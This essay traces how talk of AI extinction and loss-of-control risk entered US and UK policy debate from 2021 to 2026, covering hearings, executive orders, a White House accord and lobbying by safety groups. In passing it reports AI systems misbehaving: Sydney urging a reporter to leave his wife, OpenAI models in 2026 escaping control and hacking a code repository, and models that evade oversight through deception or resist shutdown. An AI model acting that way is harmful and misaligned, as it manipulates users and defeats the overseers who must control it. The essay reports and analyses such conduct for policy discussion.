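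A taboo like this can survive even if almost everyone privately disagrees with it. Suppose 100 scientists fear extinction from AI, and each would say so publicly if they expected ten others to do the same. If each believes they are nearly alone, all 100 will stay silent and take the others' silence as confirmation. Finding out about one another would be enough to change this, without any new argument about AI. The Center for AI Safety called this creating "common knowledge", which strictly means that everybody knows something, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on.

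Collecting signatures before publication also meant no one had to go first in public. The centre showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had already left Google and had little to lose. The statement then reached the big AI companies, where some employees signed. Google DeepMind employees who saw both Hinton's name and their own chief executive's on the list could add theirs with very little risk.

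The public warnings of spring 2023 would have changed how people in Washington judged someone who spoke of extinction. In 2021, a Senate aide told by a young researcher that AI might kill everyone could easily have concluded that the researcher was a crank. By June 2023, the aide could also conclude that the researcher was repeating what Hinton, Bengio and the head of OpenAI had said in public. He might still think they were all mistaken, but he could no longer infer much about the researcher's judgement from the remark.

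Sceptics also had to adjust. *Existential Risk?*, a letter published the following week by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, said its writer did not understand how AI could cause extinction, but conceded that the signatories included AI scientists the writer really respected and called for a conversation about realistic risks.

The involvement of executives raised a different suspicion, because they were warning about a product they were racing one another to build. A staffer could reasonably wonder whether they wanted to advertise its power or to get rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. A researcher who repeated the warning no longer looked odd, but he might look like an ally of the companies.

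### Did the statement reverse the norm?

The statement was only part of the cause, since the change had begun at least two months earlier. Akash dates the new willingness to approach policymakers to GPT-4 and the wave of interest that followed, even though he helped write the statement and might be expected to exaggerate its importance. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed the hope of bringing the subject "further into the overton window", which implies that it was already partly inside.

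Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) criticized the statement in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really*, but they also called 2023 the year in which extinction risk from AI "went mainstream". They noted that leading publications, 10 Downing Street and a White House document on AI strategy had all mentioned it. These critics had no wish to flatter the campaign, so their account is fairly good evidence that officials were using the language before most of them had seen the statement.

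The public may have been more ready for open talk of extinction than AI policy researchers in Washington were. The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a recent poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future. The question was presumably broad enough to include people worried about jobs or killer drones, but the result doesn't suggest that the public would have ridiculed a researcher for raising the risk of extinction.

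The statement added the agreement of people who had rejected or avoided the pause letter. In March, an official could still treat the alarm as a quarrel between outsiders and the companies, but not after 30 May, when the companies' leaders endorsed the most extreme part of it, using the word "extinction" rather than Altman's "significant harm". The statement was also convenient because a researcher could read its one sentence aloud in ten seconds and move on to his proposal without defending a pause or Yudkowsky's predictions.

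Reporters soon asked about extinction at the White House again. "This time," wrote the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI 14 A Very Good Sentence*, "no one laughed." Mowshowitz was delighted by the statement, so he is not a neutral witness, but the contrast with March is striking. It's hard to say how much of the change was due to the statement. In the meantime, Hinton had left Google, the president and vice president had met the heads of AI companies, and Altman had testified before the Senate. The question had also changed, since by June reporters could quote the people who ran the industry instead of a man who wanted to shut it down, as the reporter had in March.

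## How far did the language change after the statement?

Eight weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, three of the signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, testified to the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman in May.

In his *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told the senators that his research was about how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He warned that building AGI without knowing how to control it could be catastrophic, "up to and including human extinction". He put this warning in his executive summary, whereas Brundage and colleagues had kept long-term AI out of their executive summary in 2018.

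Russell also tried to explain why a machine might have aims of its own. Language models learn by imitating human writing, and people write to get something, such as a vote, a job or a spouse. A model that imitates them well may pick up similar goals, and its makers have no way to find out which ones. His example was Sydney, an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's search engine, which wrote pages urging a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. He added in a footnote that films are wrong to present machine consciousness as the danger. A chess program beats people because it is better at chess, whether or not it is conscious.

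Amodei's language was more conventional. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he introduced Anthropic as a company that develops ways to make AI "safer and more controllable". According to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Senate Judiciary Committee Continues Series of AI Hearings* (2023), he spoke of bias in the short term and risks to humanity in the longer term, and illustrated the longer-term risks with people using AI to make biological weapons. He had signed a statement about extinction two months earlier, but his example was of misuse, which officials already understood, though he may have chosen it because he thought that danger was closer.

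*Partial Transcript of Recent Senate Hearing Discussing AI X-Risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was meant to contain only a handful of quotations, but its writer found that the July 25, 2023 hearing dealt with existential risk "a surprising amount". In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that Akash had helped to start, praised the senators and witnesses for their substantive discussion of existential risk.

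The senators' press releases were tamer. Senator Blumenthal's, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, quoted him near the top on the need to control AI, then turned to election security. Senator Hawley's, *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), led with Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chains and the offshoring of jobs. By July 2023 a witness could tell senators that AI might kill everyone and keep their attention, but their press offices still preferred to emphasize other issues to voters.

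### Doomsday on the Senate's agenda

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer also held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* attributes these forums and three briefings for the whole Senate to how little senators knew about the technology.

The Senate's AI Insight Forum of 6 December 2023 was titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, submitted a written statement, *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar 2023), with the headings "Fears About God-Like AI" and "How Policymakers Should Contend With Existential AI Risks". Using these headings took no courage, because the Senate had chosen the subject. A researcher who feared looking strange in 2021 would have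 had to raise doomsday himself.

### One danger among several

Policy proposals in 2023 tended to add loss of control to a list of more familiar dangers. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published that July by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and colleagues, is an example. Its case rested on "public safety", a phrase in its subtitle, and its proposals were safety standards for the most capable models, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce the standards. Its examples of dangerous abilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, spreading personalised disinformation, mounting cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

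Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Tantum Collins were among the authors. Brundage and Avin's 2018 report had covered only intentional harm. This paper also included loss of control, though it came last.

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and one of its definitions closely resembles that list. The order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health or safety. Its three examples are helping non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

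Five months after the statement, the US government had a working definition that included loss of control. But the order treated it as one way for a model to threaten security, and did not mention extinction. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents make demands of industry for national defence, to require companies to report on their training of such models and the results of their safety tests. Without a new law from Congress, he needed an existing power, and this one rested on a security justification. An adviser who cared only about loss of control would therefore have had good reason to draft the order in much the same way, even if nobody in the White House would have ridiculed him for his concern.

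Diplomatic language was similarly mild. On 1 November the United States and 27 other countries, meeting at Bletchley Park in England, issued a declaration that referred to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

The change is easiest to see in the work of Helen Toner, who wrote about AI risk for Washington both before and after 2023. Her 2021 brief on accidents, written with Zachary Arnold, did not use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". In September 2024 she told a Senate subcommittee that AGI was "an entirely serious goal" for scientists and engineers at the leading companies, and that some of them expected to reach it within one to three years (Toner 2024). She thought the possibility of human-level AI within a decade or two called for significant preparation immediately. In her spoken remarks she said that many people inside the companies believed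 the technology could, at worst, lead to human extinction.

She had more than one reason to speak differently. Between the brief and the testimony, she spent about two years on OpenAI's board, which she left in November 2023, so she could report what people there had believed instead of speculating. The technology had also improved enormously. Still, the brief mentioned only in half a sentence that a system might resist control, and in her testimony she asked senators to plan for machines as capable as people.

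### Security language returns in 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future.

Within days, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasized chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. His department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

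The word "demonstrable" in that sentence favoured the hacking and weapons risks in Biden's definition over the evasion of human control, without any official having to call the latter absurd. A laboratory could test whether a model gave useful advice about pathogens, but nobody in June 2025 could point to a machine that had permanently escaped human control.

The 2025 language looks like the old norm, but different people chose it. Before 2023, the researchers who avoided talk of loss of control were worried about it and thought officials would not be. In 2025, the language was chosen by officials who wanted faster development and who, as far as anyone knows, were not hiding a fear of extinction. The names are also a poor guide to the work, since the British institute kept studying loss of control after "safety" was removed from its name.

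### *The Matrix*, at a hearing about China

Not everyone in Congress adopted Lutnick's language. On 25 June 2025, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, began by playing a clip from *The Matrix*. According to the hearing transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), he described the last of humankind fighting "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control".

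He then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, which would try to surveil and suppress Americans. The two warnings are hard to reconcile, because an army of machines that obeys nobody would not obey Beijing either, and beating China to AGI would not stop an American system from escaping human control.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, raised the risk of losing control of AI directly, while still giving a committee on China a reason to care. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, she asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems, and whether any country's mistake, "including our own", could create an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members".

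A routine hearing on China delighted people who wanted Congress to take AGI seriously. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Peter Wildeford's claim that it had become the most serious discussion of AGI in congressional history, though Mowshowitz still complained about the obsession with beating China. Abby Babby (2025), in *You should update on how DC is talking about AI*, advised anyone planning to talk to Washington policymakers to watch the whole hearing. Her title suggests that some readers had an outdated view of how the politicians they hoped to persuade were talking about AI.

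### How many members of Congress?

The most quoted measure of the change comes from *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 post by the head of the French think tank CeSIA. He reports that 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number has doubled roughly every 5.5 months. He cites a tracker from the AI Policy Network, which lobbies Congress on preparing for AGI and so has an interest in showing that the number is growing.

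The number can't have doubled every 5.5 months for the whole period. If five members had discussed the subject by early 2023, that rate would put the total above 700 by mid-2026, and Congress has only 535 members. Going from five to 40 takes three doublings, or about one every 13 months. The faster rate may describe only a recent increase.

The category of members who have discussed AGI is also very broad. It would include a member who wants America to build AGI before China does, even if he doesn't worry that anyone might lose control of it. The post puts these 40 members on the two lowest rungs of a ladder, which range from being aware that serious people see a big problem to being convinced of it. The author counts about three members who would make some personal sacrifice to press for safety.

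*What Washington Says About AGI*, a separate count posted on LessWrong, gives names and quotations. Its author had one AI model search for every member's public statements and another score them. He then checked the quotations he published. The models found nothing substantial from 151 members. Roughly 20 appeared to take AGI seriously, and the post names 21.

By the author's descriptions, seven of the 21 members are only or mostly concerned with losing a race to China. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Another 11 are worried about safety, and the remaining three are doubtful cases. One member was listed for saying that AI would be among the most consequential technologies of the century, which few people would dispute. If the AI Policy Network's 40 divide similarly, perhaps 20 to 25 members, or about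 one in 20, have expressed concern about AI as a danger in itself.

Some of those members relied on the scientists who spoke out in 2023. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said that he couldn't ignore the end of humanity as long as thoughtful people "like Dr. Hinton" were worried about it, even if the chance was one in a thousand. Debbie Wasserman Schultz of Florida cited experts who had helped to create the technology. But Brad Sherman of California had given a speech about machine superintelligence in 2007, so the subject had come up in Congress before, and not every member listed was new to it.

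### What the 2026 incidents changed

In 2025, Krishnamoorthi had to use a film to illustrate rogue AI. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a major repository of computer code. On 23 July, Ted Lieu, who had signed the May 2023 statement, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu demanded "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (*Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, Representative Lieu's office, 2026). Moran said that AI would and should keep advancing.

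The incident made loss of control much easier to explain, because a staffer could read about a break-in at a named company instead of having to imagine a superintelligent machine with strange goals. It was also a cyberattack, and the government already employed people to deal with those. Writing for an association of privacy professionals, LaCasse (2026) mentioned concern about "developers losing control of frontier models" as an ordinary fact about that autumn's politics in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

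In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported that his fears about AI escaping human control drew a broader response from lawmakers than earlier warnings from staff at the two companies had, and that some of the lawmakers who spoke up rarely took a forceful part in AI debates. Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, quoted a blunter statement from Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)".

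The most direct argument from a prominent politician came from Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. On 3 September he announced a bill to pause the development of more powerful AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. In his office's announcement, he gave loss of control as his reason, saying he wanted to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit systems able to overthrow human governments or subvert shutdown commands. Russell and Bostrom had worried for years about machines that resist being switched off.

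Sanders's bill has little support, but it still shows what a senator feels free to say. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who backed it, combined the old and new arguments in one statement. He called for a ban on AI "too powerful to control" and warned of risks to Americans' security, freedom and lives.

The companies chose milder words than some of their employees. Semafor reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked for national safety rules in September because of "a new chapter in AI capabilities". Anthropic had gone further in June, calling for the world to have the option to slow or pause development and warning about AI systems that improve themselves, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

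### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's commitments at length. Companies promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are to check that these controls work. None of the commitments mentions extinction or loss of control by name.

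Lutnick's department had named the same three areas in June 2025. The accord adds the promise about hacking and "alignment", a researchers' term for whether a system's aims match those of its makers. The hacking promise is probably the clearest effect of the summer's incidents on official language. It concerns a model that breaks into computers without being told to, which is a small case of loss of control.

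But the accord treats such a case as a fault that a company will find and fix. Its signatories promise that their technology "behaves as intended" and that they will promptly resolve any issues. Like Arnold and Toner's argument about accidents, this assumes that people will still be able to fix the problem. The Western Journal, a partisan outlet friendly to Trump, said more bluntly that the agreement was about protecting Americans from "artificial intelligence going rogue". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

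The same day, Trump ordered the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In 2024 Toner had defined superintelligence loosely as a system far smarter or more capable than any human. Under Trump's order, the term could cover routine software, such as a program that sorts the Agriculture Department's mail. Researchers would once have looked odd using the word in a federal building. Because it is now the official name for the whole technology, its appearance in a government document no longer shows that anyone is worried.

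The table sets eight of these texts side by side.

| Date | Text | Lead argument | Is loss of control named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* | Public safety | Yes, last of four dangerous abilities |
| 25 July 2023 | Russell's Senate testimony | Keeping control of machines more capable than people | Yes, together with extinction |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden's Executive Order 14110 | Security, the economy and public safety | Yes, last of three examples in a definition |
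| 11 February 2025 | Vance's speech in Paris | Opportunity and growth | No |
| June 2025 | Lutnick's renaming of the US institute | Innovation and "demonstrable" security risks | No |
| 25 June 2025 | Krishnamoorthi's opening statement | Competition with China, and rogue AI | Yes |
| 3 September 2026 | Senator Sanders's office on the superintelligence ban | Nobody should build what people cannot control | Yes |
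| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | Public trust and company responsibility | Not by name, but it covers models that hack unprompted |

### Who still avoids the subject?

Some safety-motivated organisations still avoid speaking openly about existential risk. The head of CeSIA writes in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that almost all the think tanks whose staff discuss the subject freely with him obscure it in public. He admits that CeSIA has done the same, and that it recently removed the risks page from its website because someone argued that this would look better.

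He also describes a joint submission that about ten organisations made to an international consultation. Most of them had signed a call for limits on dangerous AI. The final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because its drafters feared that an official who disagreed about one danger would dismiss the whole submission. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own.

This is first-hand testimony about 2026, and he admits to behaviour he now thinks was a mistake. But he runs an organisation that talks to policymakers and wants donors to fund more of that work. He also works mostly in Europe and with international bodies, and says he knows less about the United States.

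He also tried to measure the silence by searching for particular words in 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI. He found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. This method made loss of control seem a much rarer concern than it was. A commenter had an AI model read the submissions for meaning, and it found 108 that raised loss of control or something like it. The author replied that only about ten of those described a danger to humanity's existence, so mentions of extinction were in fact rare.

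In Washington, some advocates who speak openly about superintelligence still use the vocabulary of security. Connor Leahy, who in 2023 accused people of lying when they hid their real worry, now directs ControlAI's American work. The group reports giving more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, and describes its subject as the "global and national security risks from superintelligent AI". It also openly asks for a law against building superintelligence. The AI Policy Network lobbies on AGI by name as well. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, thinks the network has benefited from AI governance moving from the fringe into mainstream national security debate.

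The norm of avoiding existential-risk language has therefore ended in congressional offices, at least in the form that researchers described. Members of both parties have said in public that companies might lose control of their systems, so a visitor who says this in 2026 is repeating them. The norm has also weakened among think tanks, though the evidence for how much is limited and mostly European. Avoidance is now most visible in the executive branch, where the wording is chosen by officials and company leaders whose policy is to press ahead with AI development.

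Policy discussions also link loss of control to extinction less than they did in 2023. The incidents of 2026 let politicians talk about machines that disobey without talking about the end of humanity, and most have done so. The White House accord shows that AI models sometimes break into computers uninvited, but nothing in its commitments suggests that people might one day be unable to stop the models.

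## Did avoiding extinction talk protect credibility?

People who defended the norm expected researchers who talked about security and misuse to keep their access to officials, and researchers who talked about extinction to lose it. Caution protected researchers only if both expectations were correct. If officials would have listened just as readily to researchers who talked about extinction, any success the cautious researchers had in Washington was not due to their caution.

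### From CSET to the White House

People who argued from security got some of the best jobs for influencing AI policy. Jason Matheny left CSET for the White House in 2021 to work on technology and national security, and became head of the RAND Corporation in 2022. Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who had written about AI and cyberattacks at CSET, also joined the White House and later became its special adviser on AI.

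But Matheny was a former intelligence research director whom defence leaders trusted before CSET had published anything. A new administration would probably have wanted him whatever language CSET used. In 2007, before he joined the intelligence community, he had also published an article in *Risk Analysis* called "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction", which used asteroid impacts as its worked example. The article evidently didn't ruin his career, but a paper about AI might have done him more harm, because an asteroid impact is a much less strange danger than an AI that people can't control.

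Buchanan's career is weak evidence for a different reason. Nobody has shown that he feared extinction and kept quiet about it. He was a scholar of cyberattacks, so writing about them doesn't show that he was following a norm against discussing extinction. His expertise was also useful in itself, because the Biden administration wanted people who understood cybersecurity, chips and China. Someone who had spent the same years studying how machines might escape human control would have had less to offer, even if nobody had found him strange.

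The people who reached the White House are also easier to remember than those who spoke just as carefully and gained no influence. And holding a good position achieves little if the person in it has nothing to ask for.

A fair test would compare two researchers with the same record, one who talked to officials about extinction and one who talked to them about China. Nobody ran that test between 2018 and 2022. Most of what is known about how blunter speakers were received comes from 2023 and later.

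### Akash on Capitol Hill

Akash got most of his meetings in May and June 2023 by sending a short mass email to congressional staffers he didn't know who worked on technology policy. The email said that he was at the Center for AI Safety, described its work in a bullet point or two, and mentioned that he was working on a response to a government request for comments on AI accountability. Responding to such requests is routine in Washington, so staffers had a conventional reason to meet him. Akash was impressed by the number of replies and doubted that he could have got 50 to 70 meetings on any other subject.

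He usually introduced himself and the centre, said he was working on global security risks from advanced AI, and outlined his ideas for regulation. Then he paused for questions. Staffers often asked him to say more about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, or how the government could regulate AI without losing to China.

He had half expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but few seemed to have strong opinions about it. Some said they could easily see how AI might threaten global security. Others admitted they worried about something like Skynet, the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and were glad somebody was working on it. He concluded that the Overton window in Congress was extremely wide.

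Politeness makes these reactions hard to interpret. Akash points out that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and will not tell them that the meeting was a waste of time. The commenter who had tried this work in 2018 was more cynical, and thought that the least powerful members of Congress have the most accessible offices and that many of their staff got their jobs partly because they are good at pretending to listen. The commenter also noticed that Akash had never mentioned committees, where members negotiate most bills. Akash agreed that committees were extremely important.

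Better evidence comes from actions that carried some risk for staffers. Some introduced Akash to colleagues or sent him drafts their offices were working on, and he met two members of Congress this way. A staffer who brings a crank to his boss will look foolish, so these introductions suggest that at least a few people really found him credible.

Credibility didn't lead to much action. Akash counted about four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help with legislation. If each meeting was with a different person, they were 6 to 8 per cent of those he met. Many of the others seemed worried about extinction but had no plans to do anything about it and didn't expect their bosses to either. He later thought staffers would have taken him more seriously if he had brought draft legislation, and he wished he'd had a one-page summary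 and business cards from the start.

His meetings are also an imperfect test of arguing directly about extinction. He was willing to discuss it, but he rarely stressed loss of control and introduced his subject as global security. A defender of the norm could say that he was well received because he had partly followed it.

### Seven national-security professionals

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, thinks the norm of caution made people look less credible, when it was meant to do the opposite. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that people are very good at reading social cues. An official will conclude that a researcher's fear is shameful if the researcher sounds ashamed of it, and is more likely to treat the danger as an obvious problem if the researcher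 describes it that way.

Soares wants people to state their concerns plainly, though he accepts that they should be polite and may tell a senator that the two of them needn't agree. His examples of cowardice include someone who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger but talks about terrorists making biological weapons. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest remark any of them made was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting in as little as three years. Soares doesn't name the official, so readers can't check the story.

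His better evidence is the response to the book, which has a very direct title. He and Yudkowsky sought endorsements from about seven national-security professionals, members of the profession that researchers had most feared would laugh at them. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time to read it.

Seven people is a very small sample. Even if Soares had picked them at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of enthusiasts would run from about 29 to 96 per cent. He didn't pick them at random, and authors naturally approach people they hope will like the book. Endorsing a book is also a much smaller commitment than casting a vote or approving a budget line.

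But most people who worked in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but by the time Soares wrote, none of them had agreed to endorse it publicly. They presumably expected an endorsement to hurt them. So the fear of looking strange had not disappeared in 2025, even if politicians felt it more than researchers did.

Direct argument can also fail in a way that would have affected many people in Washington. A commenter under Soares's post warned that listeners have learned to ignore anyone who tells them to worry about a tiny chance of disaster because the stakes are so high. Soares agreed that this argument does damage, and said that people who think the danger is large should never fall back on it. But a researcher who put the risk at 1 per cent could not honestly follow his advice, because stating their view candidly would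 mean making nearly the same argument.

### Briefing British lawmakers

ControlAI, the campaign group that attacked responsible scaling policies in 2023, has tested direct argument on a much larger scale, mostly in Britain. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez describes meetings with more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were from the House of Commons, about as many were from the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She got many of the meetings by writing to people she didn't know, as Akash had.

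At the outset, people told ControlAI that lawmakers would never support a statement that mentioned extinction so strongly. One in three of the lawmakers who were briefed supported it. This is the clearest case of someone predicting that talk of extinction would put lawmakers off and being wrong.

Her method helps to explain the result. She begins by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of the leading companies have warned of extinction, then hands over the list of people who signed the May 2023 statement. She raises extinction directly but relies on the signatories' credibility, because she thinks a policy adviser lacks the authority to make the case alone. If she opened with her own claim that AI might cause extinction, the listener would ask how. The lawmaker reads the names and sometimes remarks on one, such as Bill Gates. After that, she explains how companies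 develop AI and why they might lose control of it.

The wording that lawmakers support is also milder than the briefings. ControlAI's four-sentence *Campaign Statement* first reports that experts have called for the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, then praises specialised AI and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It ends by asking the government to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. A lawmaker can sign this without personally predicting that AI will kill anyone, and a Labour member who signs is asking a Labour government to keep its word. García Martínez says that those who sign acknowledge the concern about extinction, which is fair, but the argument they sign is largely about security.

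The results have improved since. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) says that about half of the British lawmakers briefed go on to support the campaign. The forum post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) counts 125 supporters by 5 May 2026, won by about three full-time staff in 16 months, or roughly 94 a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign that also asked lawmakers to back a specific position, won about 45 a year, though it started with a far more familiar subject.

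All these figures come from ControlAI or people close to it. lgonza belongs to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and discloses the conflict. The conversion rate also covers only lawmakers who accepted a meeting, and those who thought the subject ridiculous would most likely have ignored the email. The lawmakers' decisions were not independent either, since there is little risk in joining a hundred colleagues already on a list. ControlAI describes this effect as part of its strategy. It could explain much of the rise from a third to a half even if the briefings became no more persuasive.

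ControlAI also reached less powerful people than Matheny and Buchanan did. lgonza found records of 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies over roughly the same period, and about one between ministers and ControlAI. ControlAI's directness may have had nothing to do with the gap, since it concentrated on backbenchers and peers and the industry had far more money. The group's success shows that blunt speakers could win over individual lawmakers, but it is little evidence that they could win the confidence of a government.

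Legislation has been slower to follow. ControlAI drafted a bill to prevent the development of superintelligence, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private member's bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time.

The American results are more limited. According to lgonza, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices after about nine months, with the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee. These offices were evidently willing to meet a group that wanted to ban superintelligence. But ControlAI's page about its American work counts briefings and messages from constituents, and gives no number of lawmakers who support the ban.

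### The press turns hostile

Press coverage in 2023 gives some support to the second half of the prediction. Nature's editorial against doomsday talk appeared within weeks of the Center for AI Safety's statement. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, reports that a week after the editorial, the Washington Post published an article on how elite universities had become fixated on an AI apocalypse. The article called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. A staffer who read it would have had a new reason to be wary of anyone who raised the subject.

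Politico's investigation of the fellows funded by Open Philanthropy, which Lazzaro relayed in October, concerned people who had worked quietly. The complaint was that a wealthy funder had placed people with an unusual worry inside government without most of the public noticing, and their discretion made this look worse. A researcher who had told every office from the start that he feared extinction would have given a journalist less to expose.

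One could also argue that the fellows got into trouble because other people had started to speak openly. Few reporters would have cared about the private worries of Senate fellows in 2021. By October 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a statement about extinction, and the subject had become news. Both accounts fit the timing, and in either case, years of careful language did not protect the network once outsiders became curious about it.

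A related charge is that talk of existential risk serves the AI industry by making its products sound powerful and drawing attention away from the harm they already do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics have to show both that talk of extinction caused the investment in AI or made technology executives prominent, and that this investment and prominence distract people from present harms. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the interest and investment, and the faster AI development that followed made more people worry about existential risk. It concedes that executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could be a distraction, as could abstract warnings that play down current harms.

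The charge of helping AI companies can damage a researcher's credibility even if it is false, because an official who suspects it will discount what he says. But researchers who avoid talking about extinction can face the same suspicion. A researcher who wanted the government to license the largest AI models could look like an ally of the companies that could afford a licence, whether he cited the risk of extinction or of biological weapons.

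There is little sign that the hostile coverage kept many people out of policy discussions. Biden's executive order in October included loss of control, and the Senate held its forum on doomsday scenarios that December. Individual researchers may still have lost invitations that autumn without anyone telling them why.

### Two readings of a vetoed bill

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Soares describes the bill as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised friends who helped draft it to say much more explicitly that AI might cause extinction and that regulation needed real force, but they didn't take his advice. By his account, the first drafts were already mild, and the legislature weakened the bill further before passing it.

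One of Soares's friends took the veto as proof that Soares had been wrong. In the friend's view, the bill had been slightly too controversial, a slightly weaker one might have become law, and talk of extinction would only have made the controversy worse.

Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, said regulation would put America behind China, and that JD Vance said it would entrench the big technology companies. Both were treating AI as a normal young industry that regulation could stifle. Soares concluded that nobody had conveyed the risk of extinction. He also thinks the mildness of the bill looked suspicious, since people who really expected everyone to die would be unlikely to settle for annual reports.

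He admits that the evidence fits both readings, but it may fit his less well than he thinks. Cruz and Vance had no vote on the California bill and were talking about regulation in general, so their remarks are poor evidence of why a Democratic governor refused to sign it. The friend's reading has a weakness too, because no one can know whether an even milder bill would have passed or been worth passing. The bill was also debated in Sacramento rather than Washington, and after the Washington norm had faded.

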